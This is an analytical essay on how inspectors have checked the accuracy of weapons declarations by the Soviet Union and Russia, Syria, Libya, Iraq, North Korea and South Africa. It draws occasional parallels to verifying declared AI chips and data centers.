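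The US State Department concluded that Russia "retains an undeclared chemical weapons program", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands accused Russia of murdering Navalny in prison with epibatidine, a frog toxin. They relied on their own laboratory tests of samples from his body, according to FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny Shows Cost* (2026).

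There is a strong case that Russia left the agents out of its declaration. The poisonings alone would not show what its laboratories held at the time, but Mirzayanov had described the agents more than 25 years before Salisbury, when he had nothing to gain by it and risked prison.

A few grams of a chemical weapon can kill many people, so Russia could have declared its 40,000-tonne stockpile exactly and still omitted its most advanced weapons. Similarly, a government could report nearly all its AI chips and leave out a small cluster of the newest ones.

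### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union ratified in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The convention has no inspectors. From 1987 its members were supposed to exchange information every year about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added questions about past weapons programs, in an annex to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1992). Nobody checks the answers, and a government that sends none faces no penalty.

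The first public evidence that the Soviets were breaking the convention came from an accident. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first found that explanation plausible.

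After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson was able to take a team to the city, and they published their results in *Science* in 1994. The team interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Farther south along the same line, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. Bad meat would not have left such a pattern. Autopsy tissue that local pathologists had preserved also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of them.

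People who had worked in the program revealed its scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that developed germ weapons. Because of his account, American and British officials pressed Moscow in private and in January 1991 visited four of the institutes, where their hosts denied developing germ weapons. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and, as Ken Alibek, described production on an industrial scale. Experts have questioned some of his more dramatic claims, but he and Pasechnik agreed that Biopreparat had developed germ weapons.

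In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin banned work on biological weapons. An *Izvestiya* headline listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* read "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". In its declaration that year Russia acknowledged an offensive program that had run from 1946 to March 1992. The Soviet Union had therefore broken the convention for 17 years, and for the last five it had submitted yearly declarations that concealed the program.

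American and British officials thought the new declaration was also incomplete. In it, Russia denied that the Soviet Union had ever stockpiled germ weapons and disclosed far less about the civilian institutes than the defectors had. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to visit each other's sites. The Russians admitted visitors to civilian institutes but not to their military laboratories, and the visits soon ended. The State Department later reported that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive program, which Russia denied (both reported by RFE/RL).

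### Did inspection make the declarations more accurate?

| | Missiles | Chemical weapons | Germ weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could inspect | US teams, at every listed site | The OPCW, from 1997 | Nobody, by right |
| Main omission | 72 SS-23s given to allies | Novichok agents | The whole program, until 1992 |
| Who revealed it | East Germany's defense ministry | A chemist from the program | Defectors, then Yeltsin |

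The declarations appear to have been more accurate where there was more inspection. A difference between governments cannot explain this, because all three sets of declarations overlapped in the late 1980s. But inspectors did not uncover any of the main omissions, which all lay outside the places they could visit. If inspection helped, it did so mostly by discouraging lies about declared sites. The 1987 chemical figure may be an example, since no foreigner could check it at the time, but the Soviets were negotiating a treaty that would let inspectors do so later.

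States may also accept inspection where they have less to hide. Moscow let American teams into its missile bases after it had already decided to give up the missiles, and in the 1990s Russia kept foreigners out of the military germ laboratories that worried them most. If so, the inspections were more a sign of honesty than a cause of it, and a state's choice of which data centers to open would itself be evidence of where it had something to hide.

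This explanation does not fully account for the germ weapons. Western governments had also accepted a convention without inspectors in 1972, and the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspectors in 2001. Germ weapons are also much harder to inspect than missiles. A laboratory can destroy its stock in an afternoon and regrow it from a vial, which makes inspection unattractive and lying easy.

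The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a banned cruise missile and flight-testing it by the late 2000s. Russia denied that the missile broke the range limit, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The timing suggests that inspections had been holding Russia back, but Russia also had more reason to cheat by then. By 2007 Vladimir Putin was complaining that the treaty bound Russia while its neighbors built such missiles freely.

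## Chemical weapons declarations by Syria and Libya

Russia probably declared its chemical weapons tonnage accurately but left out its newest agents. Syria and Libya also declared stockpiles and let inspectors watch the destruction, but both left out some weapons. In each country, inspectors saw the undeclared weapons only after the government had fallen. Inspectors had said for a decade that Syria's declaration was wrong, but they had raised no public alarm about Libya's.

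### What a state must declare

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to submit a declaration to the OPCW. The state must list every chemical weapon it owns or has on its territory, with quantities and precise locations, and every facility that has produced such weapons since 1946. It must also report past transfers to and from other countries and submit a plan for destroying what it has.

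A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the state holds it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, in a type and quantity that fits that use. Waterworks can therefore store chlorine without declaring it as a weapon, but a cylinder of chlorine that an air force intends to drop on a town is a chemical weapon. Bombs and shells designed to carry poison count even when empty. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) explains that the convention puts these in its third category, along with other equipment for releasing chemical weapons.

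Inspectors visit each declared site, compare its contents with the list and watch the state destroy them. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a place that is not on the list, but none had done so by the time the Syrian government fell in December 2024. In 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, also allowed inspectors to visit any site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian program, unless the organization's director-general considered the visit unwarranted. Inspectors could use this power only if someone knew which site to name.

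### Syria's stockpile

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month to avoid air strikes, under pressure from the United States and Russia.

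Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and more than 1,200 empty munitions. Nidal Sheikhani, who runs a center that documents chemical attacks, put the chemicals at around 1,200 tons in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency SANA. Syria declared 26 locations, according to the OPCW.

Little of the stockpile was finished poison. Syria had about 20 tonnes of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, but it kept its nerve agents mainly as ingredients. The largest item was about 580 tonnes of methylphosphonyl difluoride, or DF, which forms sarin when mixed with isopropyl alcohol.

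The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralized the DF and the mustard agent at sea that summer, and companies in several countries had destroyed the rest by January 2016. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Syria thus gave up most of a working arsenal during a civil war, more safely than bombing would have destroyed it.

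As in Russia, watching the destruction did not establish that the declaration was complete, and even a tiny omission would have mattered. The reaction requires about 71 kilograms of DF to make 100 kilograms of sarin, or one part in 8,000 of the DF Syria declared.

### How inspectors found the gaps

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to question Syria about its declaration. The team took samples, interviewed people who had worked in the program, asked for records and went back repeatedly when the answers were inconsistent.

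Sampling produced some of the clearest results. Nerve agents break down into other chemicals that can remain in pipes, containers and soil for years, so laboratories can sometimes tell what an emptied building was used for. Within the team's first year, laboratories found traces linked to sarin and to VX, a more persistent nerve agent, in samples from a military research site where Syria had declared no such work. Syria had also described one of its production plants as never used, but in 2020 the team concluded that Syrians had made nerve agent there or loaded it into weapons. Inspectors checking data centers would have less evidence, since a removed chip leaves no residue.

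The team used records for a form of production accounting. Syria said, for example, that it had converted about 2,000 aerial bombs designed for chemical agents into conventional ones and then used or destroyed them, but did not provide enough evidence for inspectors to confirm this. Interviews were probably the weakest method while Assad was in power, because scientists who contradicted the official account would have been admitting to a crime that their own government denied.

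The OPCW recorded each unresolved inconsistency as an "outstanding issue". It has opened 26 since 2014 and closed seven. According to Fadel Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times by October 2024 in response to the OPCW's questions. Abdulghany heads an advocacy group, the Syrian Network for Human Rights, and his article is an opinion piece, but the amendments are a matter of record. With each one, Syria conceded that the previous version had been incomplete or wrong.

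The questioning became less productive over time. The two sides had held more than 20 rounds of meetings by November 2020, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020). From 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the team's experts, which delayed the next round by about two years.

An outstanding issue does not prove that a stockpile exists. War had destroyed some records and sites, and armies lose track of equipment, as the Soviet army may have done with some of its tanks. The OPCW has therefore written of "potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions. But a government with innocent explanations could have settled more than seven issues in ten years and would have had no reason to keep out an expert.

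### Sarin after 2014

The strongest evidence against Syria's declaration came from sarin attacks in 2017. According to OPCW investigators, the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March. On 4 April sarin killed dozens of people in the nearby town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint OPCW-UN investigation held the Syrian government responsible. If the air force had sarin in 2017, either Syria's original declaration in 2013 was false because it had kept some chemicals back, or Syria had made more later without declaring it.

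Investigators tied the sarin to Syria's program partly through an industrial chemical called hexamine. Mixing DF with isopropyl alcohol produces one molecule of hydrogen fluoride for every molecule of sarin. This corrosive acid eats into the bomb and spoils the agent, so weapon makers add a substance that binds it. Syria used hexamine, unlike American designers, and had declared about 80 tonnes of it. Investigators found hexamine in samples from the attacks. Abdulghany calls hexamine a "technical signature" linking government forces to the Ghouta and Ltamenah attacks.

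Hexamine alone would be weak evidence, because it is also used in some military explosives and in fuel tablets for camping stoves. The joint investigation also compared the sarin from Khan Shaykhun with the OPCW's data on the DF that Syria had handed over. The sarin and the DF contained the same unusual impurities, which depend on how a factory makes its DF, so the investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely come from Syria's original stockpile. The match could not show who had taken the DF or when, and the Syrian and Russian governments blamed rebels. But the rebels had no air force, and the investigators concluded that the sarin in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun had come from aircraft.

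Chlorine attacks, such as the one on Douma in April 2018, are weaker evidence about the accuracy of Syria's declaration. They broke the convention's ban on using chemical weapons, but a government can buy chlorine at any time, so Syria need not have hidden any when it made its declaration in 2013.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all the weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021, some seven years after inspectors had first found gaps in its declaration, the member states suspended its voting rights and other privileges in the organization, but this did not lead to a fuller declaration.

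### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. But it said it did not know enough to identify what Assad's government had left out of its declaration, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). The OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 further locations that might have been part of the program, about four times the number that Assad's government had declared.

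By November 2025 inspectors had visited 15 of these suspected locations and four declared ones, and collected over 6,000 documents. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of papers. Laboratories also found two chemical warfare agents in decaying buried barrels.

In May 2026, after 17 months of cooperation, inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany puts the total at more than 70 munitions and says the team also found hexamine and ingredients for sarin. The bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to SANA's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (2026).

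The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report of 24 May, describes the situation just after the discovery. All the declared chemicals and production facilities were gone, but 19 issues were still open and the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". At least four of the visited locations might be ones Syria should have declared.

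In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, two storage sites and the empty munitions, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. It was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions.

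These discoveries show that Syria's old declaration was false, but they give little indication of how much it left out. The 42 bombs were empty, and the inspectors have not announced finding any large quantity of agent. Assad's forces may have used up what they kept, destroyed it or hidden it somewhere that inspectors have not reached. In June a British diplomat called the weapons further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, while France's delegate said they were "only just beginning to reveal" the hidden program, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. France may be right that more will emerge, but so far that is an expectation.

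Russia disputes that the finds implicate Assad. Its delegate told the Security Council in September that armed groups had controlled much of Syria during the war and that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons. Both points are true, but the Islamic State is known for using mustard agent in shells, whereas the finds were aircraft bombs and rockets of types that investigators had already linked to the Syrian military. The new government has its own reasons to blame Assad, since cooperation helps it get sanctions lifted, but it could hardly have invented the evidence that inspectors collected before it took power.

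In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, although 19 issues were still open. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, but the members had loosened that condition the previous November so that progress could be enough. It was sensible to reward the government for its openness, but a state can have full rights without having a complete declaration.

The search continues. In October Sheikhani said that Syria had handed over around 100,000 documents. In November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, reported that a team had identified what looked like equipment for making or using chemical weapons (SANA, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). Some questions may never be answered. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW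 does not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration". He cited the Israeli air strikes, some of which targeted chemical sites after Assad fell, to keep the weapons from extremists. The strikes may also have destroyed evidence. The new authorities have had lapses too. The army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

### Libya's hidden shells

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his chemical and nuclear weapons programs. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, some 1,400 tonnes of ingredients and more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs. Bulldozers crushed the bombs within weeks while inspectors watched. Governments cited Libya as a model of voluntary disarmament.

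Destroying the mustard agent took much longer. Libya began in October 2010 and had neutralized a little over half when equipment broke down in February 2011. An uprising began the same month, the inspectors left, and by October the rebels had killed Gaddafi.

In November 2011 Libya's new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed over a tonne of additional mustard agent. At Libya's request, they also examined several hundred munitions, mostly artillery shells, and determined that these were chemical weapons that Libya had to declare. With American and German help, Libya finished destroying its mustard agent, including the filled munitions, in early 2014.

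The mustard agent that Gaddafi's government left out of its declaration came to only about 5% of the amount it declared. But it had declared its mustard agent in bulk containers and its bombs as empty, so the shells it kept back were the part of the arsenal that soldiers could have fired at once. A single accuracy percentage would not show that the undeclared part was the most usable.

### Why the truth came out after the governments fell

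| | Syria | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the convention | 2013 | 2004 |
| Declared chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes | About 25 tonnes of mustard agent, 1,400 tonnes of ingredients |
| Inspectors' public position before the government fell | Declaration inaccurate and incomplete | No public challenge |
| Undeclared weapons seen later | Dozens of empty bombs and rockets, 2026 | Several hundred filled munitions and over a tonne of mustard agent, 2012 |

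A new government has less to lose by disclosing its predecessor's weapons. Assad's officials could not have declared the bombs used at Khan Shaykhun without incriminating themselves, whereas their successors want to put those officials on trial. The change of government also gives inspectors archives, guides and witnesses who can speak more freely. It does not provide full disclosure, however, because the people who know the most may have fled or have reason to keep quiet.

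Before Assad fell, inspectors in Syria had overseen the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, shown that Syria had concealed nerve agent work, and linked government forces to sarin attacks. They had also compiled the questions that guided the later search. The finds of 2026 confirmed their main conclusion, that Syria's declaration was incomplete, although the inspectors had not been able to say where the missing weapons were.

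Inspectors had less reason to look for omissions in Libya's declaration than in Syria's. Gaddafi had volunteered to disarm, and his forces were not using chemical weapons, so inspectors had no attack samples to compare with the declared stock. His reputation for cooperation may also have led them to question the declaration less closely.

Libya's undeclared shells came to light because rebels won the war. If they had lost, Libya might still appear to have declared everything. But the fall of a government does not always expose a hidden arsenal. After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, searchers did not find the stockpiles that Washington had accused Saddam Hussein of hiding.

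## Iraq, North Korea and South Africa: declarations checked against past production

For years, inspectors had added up what Iraq must have made, and the total did not match what Iraq could show them. The United States relied partly on this mismatch when it accused Iraq of hiding weapons. Nuclear inspectors made the same kind of comparison in North Korea in 1992 and found that the country's declaration was false. They also made it in South Africa, where the results supported the government's declaration, which was true.

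In production accounting, inspectors add up everything a state has made or imported and subtract what it has exported, used or destroyed. The remainder should equal what the state declares. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, called this a "material balance" and described it in the *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996). This method can indicate an undeclared stock even when nobody knows where the stock is.

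Its weakness is that errors in the large figures end up in the small one. Iraq used more than 100,000 chemical munitions in the 1980s, according to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. If Iraq overstated that use by 1%, it could keep a thousand munitions and the accounts would still balance, while an understatement of 1% would make a thousand munitions it had already used appear to be missing.

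### Iraq's hidden weapons and the missing growth medium

When the Gulf War ended in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons program. An embargo stopped it from selling oil until it did. In April Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam Hussein's senior ministers, wrote to the UN that Iraq had no biological weapons program. Iraq had in fact hidden bombs and missile warheads filled with anthrax spores and botulinum toxin. Most of its officials expected the inspectors to stay for only a couple of months, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare*.

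In late June 1991, IAEA inspectors photographed hidden uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots over their heads. Iraq's leadership panicked, and Mahmud Bilal, a senior weapons scientist, recalled receiving a telephone order to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. He replied that this was impossible, but over the summer his crews blew up most of them with no inspectors present.

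Iraq told UNSCOM in March 1992 that it had secretly destroyed missiles and chemical weapons, but it still did not mention biological weapons. It also falsely claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when the true number was 83, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Claiming six extra missiles helped Iraq conceal undeclared tests and its attempts to build its own engines. Officials can avoid explaining what happened to weapons by claiming to have destroyed them without witnesses.

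In May 1992, and again in March 1995, Iraq declared that its only biological program had been a small defensive one with a staff of ten. Inspectors had found no germ weapons, so they looked for the materials needed to make them. One of these was growth medium, a nutrient mixture on which bacteria grow. Iraq acknowledged that it had imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988.

Iraq said that hospitals needed the medium to test samples from patients. But UNSCOM pointed out in an April 1995 report (United Nations 1995) that, by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the 1988 imports would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed them for only four or five years. They came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because opened medium spoils quickly. The order also left out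 the kinds that hospitals used most.

Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to hospitals in provinces where rioters destroyed it after the war, along with the paperwork, and none to provinces without riots. It produced documents to support this but later conceded it had "recreated" them. It also called the purchase a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM knew of more purchases in 1989 and 1990. These purchases may explain why The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts total imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes.

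The missing medium showed that Iraq's explanation was false, but not that Iraq had made weapons with it. Other evidence suggested that it had. A supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to buy anthrax strains well suited to weapons, though Iraq flatly denied it. Iraq described Al Hakam as an animal feed plant, but the original design included air filters suited to work with infectious material. Britain's Iraq Inquiry records that by late 1994 UNSCOM considered Iraq's biological declarations "fundamentally wrong".

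### The admissions of 1995

Iraq abandoned its earlier account of its weapons programs in the summer of 1995. Credit has gone both to inspectors and to Hussein Kamel, a defector and son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the programs.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April | UNSCOM reports that 17 tonnes of growth medium are missing |
| 1 July | Iraq admits producing germ agents for an offensive program, but denies putting them in weapons |
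| 4 August | Iraq submits a new "full, final and complete" declaration that repeats the denial |
| 7 August | Kamel leaves Baghdad for Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq withdraws the declaration and admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
| 20 August | Iraqi officials direct inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at Kamel's chicken farm |
| 22 August | Inspectors interview Kamel in Amman |

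The accounting probably explains the admission of 1 July, at least in part, since it had left Iraq with a story that nobody believed. Kamel's defection cannot explain it, because he defected five weeks later. Iraq also hoped to gain from the admission. In late May Aziz had offered to address the biological question if UNSCOM declared the missile and chemical files closed, which he hoped would help to end the embargo. But he could bargain with the biological question only because the inspectors had refused to drop it.

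Kamel's defection was the main reason for the August disclosures. Iraqi officials listed the filled weapons before anyone from UNSCOM had spoken to him, presumably because they expected him to talk. They claimed he had hidden everything from the rest of the leadership. Kamel called this a joke, according to the UNSCOM/IAEA interview notes, *Note for the File*.

The documents from the farm also showed that Iraq had lied about the nerve agent VX. In March 1995 it had declared that it made VX only in a laboratory, between 1987 and 1988, and gave up because the product was poor. UNSCOM concluded from the documents that the program had run from 1985 to 1990 and had reached industrial scale. In September Iraq admitted making 65 tonnes of one ingredient in 1990, enough for about 90 tonnes of VX.

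Kamel also told the inspectors, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed", and claimed to have ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. These statements received less attention. He had broken with Saddam and had little reason to protect him, and in the same interview he said that the government was hiding two missile launchers and technical blueprints. Gunmen killed Kamel in February 1996, days after he returned to Iraq, and the notes of the interview remained secret until early 2003.

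### Why Iraq could not prove the destruction

Kamel was largely right, but UNSCOM could not rely on his word. Iraq told the Security Council in 1997 that it had kept no written or visual records of the destruction because it had not expected to have to prove it to anyone. Inspectors had to work from craters, fragments and interviews with people who had lied to them before.

Some of the evidence Iraq did offer was wrong. It produced a document to show that crews had destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but UNSCOM checked aerial photographs from that day and found no warheads and no destruction there. The crews may have destroyed them on another date, but the inspectors then had to doubt Iraq's other dates too.

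Iraq had also falsely listed its biological bombs and warheads as chemical ones, so when it admitted their real purpose in 1995, the chemical balance no longer added up. In its final accounting, which the United Nations published in 1999, UNSCOM wrote that it could not present a balance for biological weapons at all. It trusted neither Iraq's production figures nor its destruction figures.

Even a genuine document could add to the doubts about a declaration. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi air force paper on the use of chemical bombs in the war with Iran, and officials promptly took it back. Iraq had declared dropping about 19,500 bombs, but the paper indicated about 13,000. That left 6,500 bombs, holding roughly 1,000 tonnes of agent, unaccounted for.

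The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A new UN body, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections on 27 November 2002 and started its list of unresolved issues from UNSCOM's final accounting. The central questions in 2003 were therefore still about what Iraq had done in 1991.

### The declaration of December 2002

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq 30 days to submit a new, complete declaration. On 7 December Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages and said it had no banned weapons. Most of the material repeated earlier declarations. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspection commission UNMOVIC, told the council in January that the declaration seemed to contain no new evidence that would settle the open questions.

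Iraq said that it had made about 8,500 liters of anthrax and destroyed all of it. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that UNSCOM estimated Iraq could have made 25,000 liters. Powell also said that Hussein Kamel's defection had led to the truth about VX, but he did not mention that Kamel had said the weapons no longer existed.

Blix was more careful about the missing items. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", he told the council, though he did not rule it out. In less than four months his teams carried out more than 700 inspections. They found some empty chemical warheads, and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpile. Iraq had also begun to offer physical evidence. In February and March 2003 its workers dug up the remains of 104 biological bombs at a firing range while inspectors watched. UNSCOM had seen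 24 earlier, bringing the total to 128 of the 157 bombs Iraq by then said it had filled.

The American and British case also relied on intelligence unrelated to accounting, notably an informant's description of biological weapons factories on trucks. The invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group then spent more than a year searching. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible signs of renewed chemical weapons production and no evidence of the truck factories. It judged that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and probably its bulk agent, but it could not document that the destruction was complete. The group's leader, Charles Duelfer, told senators that he could not answer every question about retained stocks but believed none existed, RFE/RL reported.

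Iraq's denial was not quite true. American troops later found about 5,000 chemical munitions, all made before 1991 and many corroded. Iraq may have lost track of some of them among its many ordinary shells. One official had also kept samples of bacteria until 2003, and the intelligence service ran laboratories that Iraq never declared. But none of this amounted to the usable arsenal that Washington had described.

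The searchers also learned what had happened to some of the missing anthrax. The Washington Times (2005) reported that in April 1991 the staff of Rihab Taha, the scientist in charge of Al Hakam, moved some of it to a bungalow near one of Saddam's palaces. Later that year they deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it beside a barracks of Saddam's special guard. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, the main reason they gave for keeping quiet was fear of what the regime would do if it learned where they had put it.

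The same investigators concluded that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of liters of anthrax. A former member of the program said that about 550 kilograms of the "lost" growth medium had gone into making it. So the inspectors had been right that Iraq made more than it declared. Many governments had treated the difference as a stockpile, although the accounting could not show whether any anthrax was left.

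Saddam may not have wanted to remove all doubt. The survey group found that senior Iraqi officials saw Iran as the country's main enemy. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the US reaction to his keeping inspectors out. He was explaining a disastrous decision in hindsight, so this may be only part of the truth.

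### North Korea's plutonium

Nuclear material is easier to account for than bacteria. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. They also retain some evidence of their history.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept the required inspections until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a state must separate it chemically to use it in a bomb. A bomb takes several kilograms, so the declared amount was far too little for one.

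IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant at Yongbyon where the work had taken place, and laboratories analyzed the particles. Plutonium-241 decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium that has already built up, so the ratio of americium to plutonium gives the date of the last separation. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed one year after separation, and about 13% after three.

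The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium North Korea presented also differed in composition from the traces in the waste it presented. A single batch of fuel would have left matching plutonium in both, so there had to be more plutonium, more waste, or both.

These measurements showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium it omitted. The reactor had shut down for more than two months in 1989, and its operators could have replaced some of the fuel then. Outside estimates of the undeclared plutonium ranged from almost none to about 10 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs.

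American satellite photographs showed two places near Yongbyon that appeared to hold undeclared waste. Samples from them might have settled how much plutonium North Korea had produced. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which would let its inspectors visit sites that the state had not opened to them. North Korea refused, calling the sites military, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect.

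Measurements of selected fuel rods still in the reactor would have shown how long each had been in use, and therefore whether the operators had replaced any in 1989. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded all of the roughly 8,000 rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed. An agreement with the United States that October froze the reactor but put off the full investigation of the 1992 declaration for years, and the investigation never took place.

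North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The test did not settle the old question, because by then it had extracted far more plutonium from the rods it unloaded in 1994. In 2008 it declared a little under 40 kilograms of plutonium and gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records. The figure was plausible, but talks on verifying it broke down that December, largely over whether inspectors could take samples.

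### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the same treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that October. The inventory included highly enriched uranium, which is used in nuclear bombs, but the government did not disclose that it had once built such bombs.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant splits it into a small product with much more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste with less. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the amount going in must equal the amount coming out:

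uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

South Africa made its bomb material at a pilot plant near Pretoria that ran from 1978 to 1990. The inspectors could calculate how much the plant should have produced, but the result was very sensitive to how much uranium-235 was left in the waste. If the waste contained 0.46% uranium-235, the plant would have made about 2.8 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium from each tonne of natural uranium. At 0.44%, it would have made about 3.0 kilograms, or 8% more. South Africa's bombs used roughly 55 kilograms each, so an 8% error over six bombs would come to about 26 kilograms, or nearly half a bomb.

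At first the figures did not balance, and it seemed that the plant could have made more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. The inspectors went through the plant's daily operating logs, questioned the staff and studied the waste. By September 1992 the agency had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. He invited the IAEA to see whatever it wanted. Inspectors, now including weapons specialists, traced the uranium from the enrichment plant to the state arms company and back after technicians melted it down. They visited the buildings where the company had made and stored the bombs, and watched workers fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. They concluded that the uranium-235 balance was consistent with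 the declaration, given the normal uncertainty of such data.

That left room for a small hidden quantity, and the agency did not conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. But no evidence has since contradicted the inventory. Nelson Mandela's government, which took over in 1994 and had little reason to protect its predecessors, reported no hidden stock.

### Believing a government that has lied

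South Africa had also misled people, concealing its bombs for 20 months after joining the treaty and destroying the design papers before de Klerk's speech. The IAEA could still accept the inventory because much of the evidence did not depend on the government's word. Plant workers had written the logs to run the plant, years before anyone planned to show them to foreigners. A forger would have had to alter more than a decade of entries so that they agreed with each other and with the uranium in storage.

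Iraq's denial in 2002 had no such support. A denial is good evidence only if a guilty government would be less likely to make it than an innocent one, and Iraq had denied having germ weapons for four years after filling them. To be believed, it needed to offer evidence that a government with hidden weapons could not, such as the remains of nearly every bomb. It was recovering bomb remains when the invasion began, but the bulk anthrax its staff had poured onto the ground 12 years earlier could never be counted in the same way.

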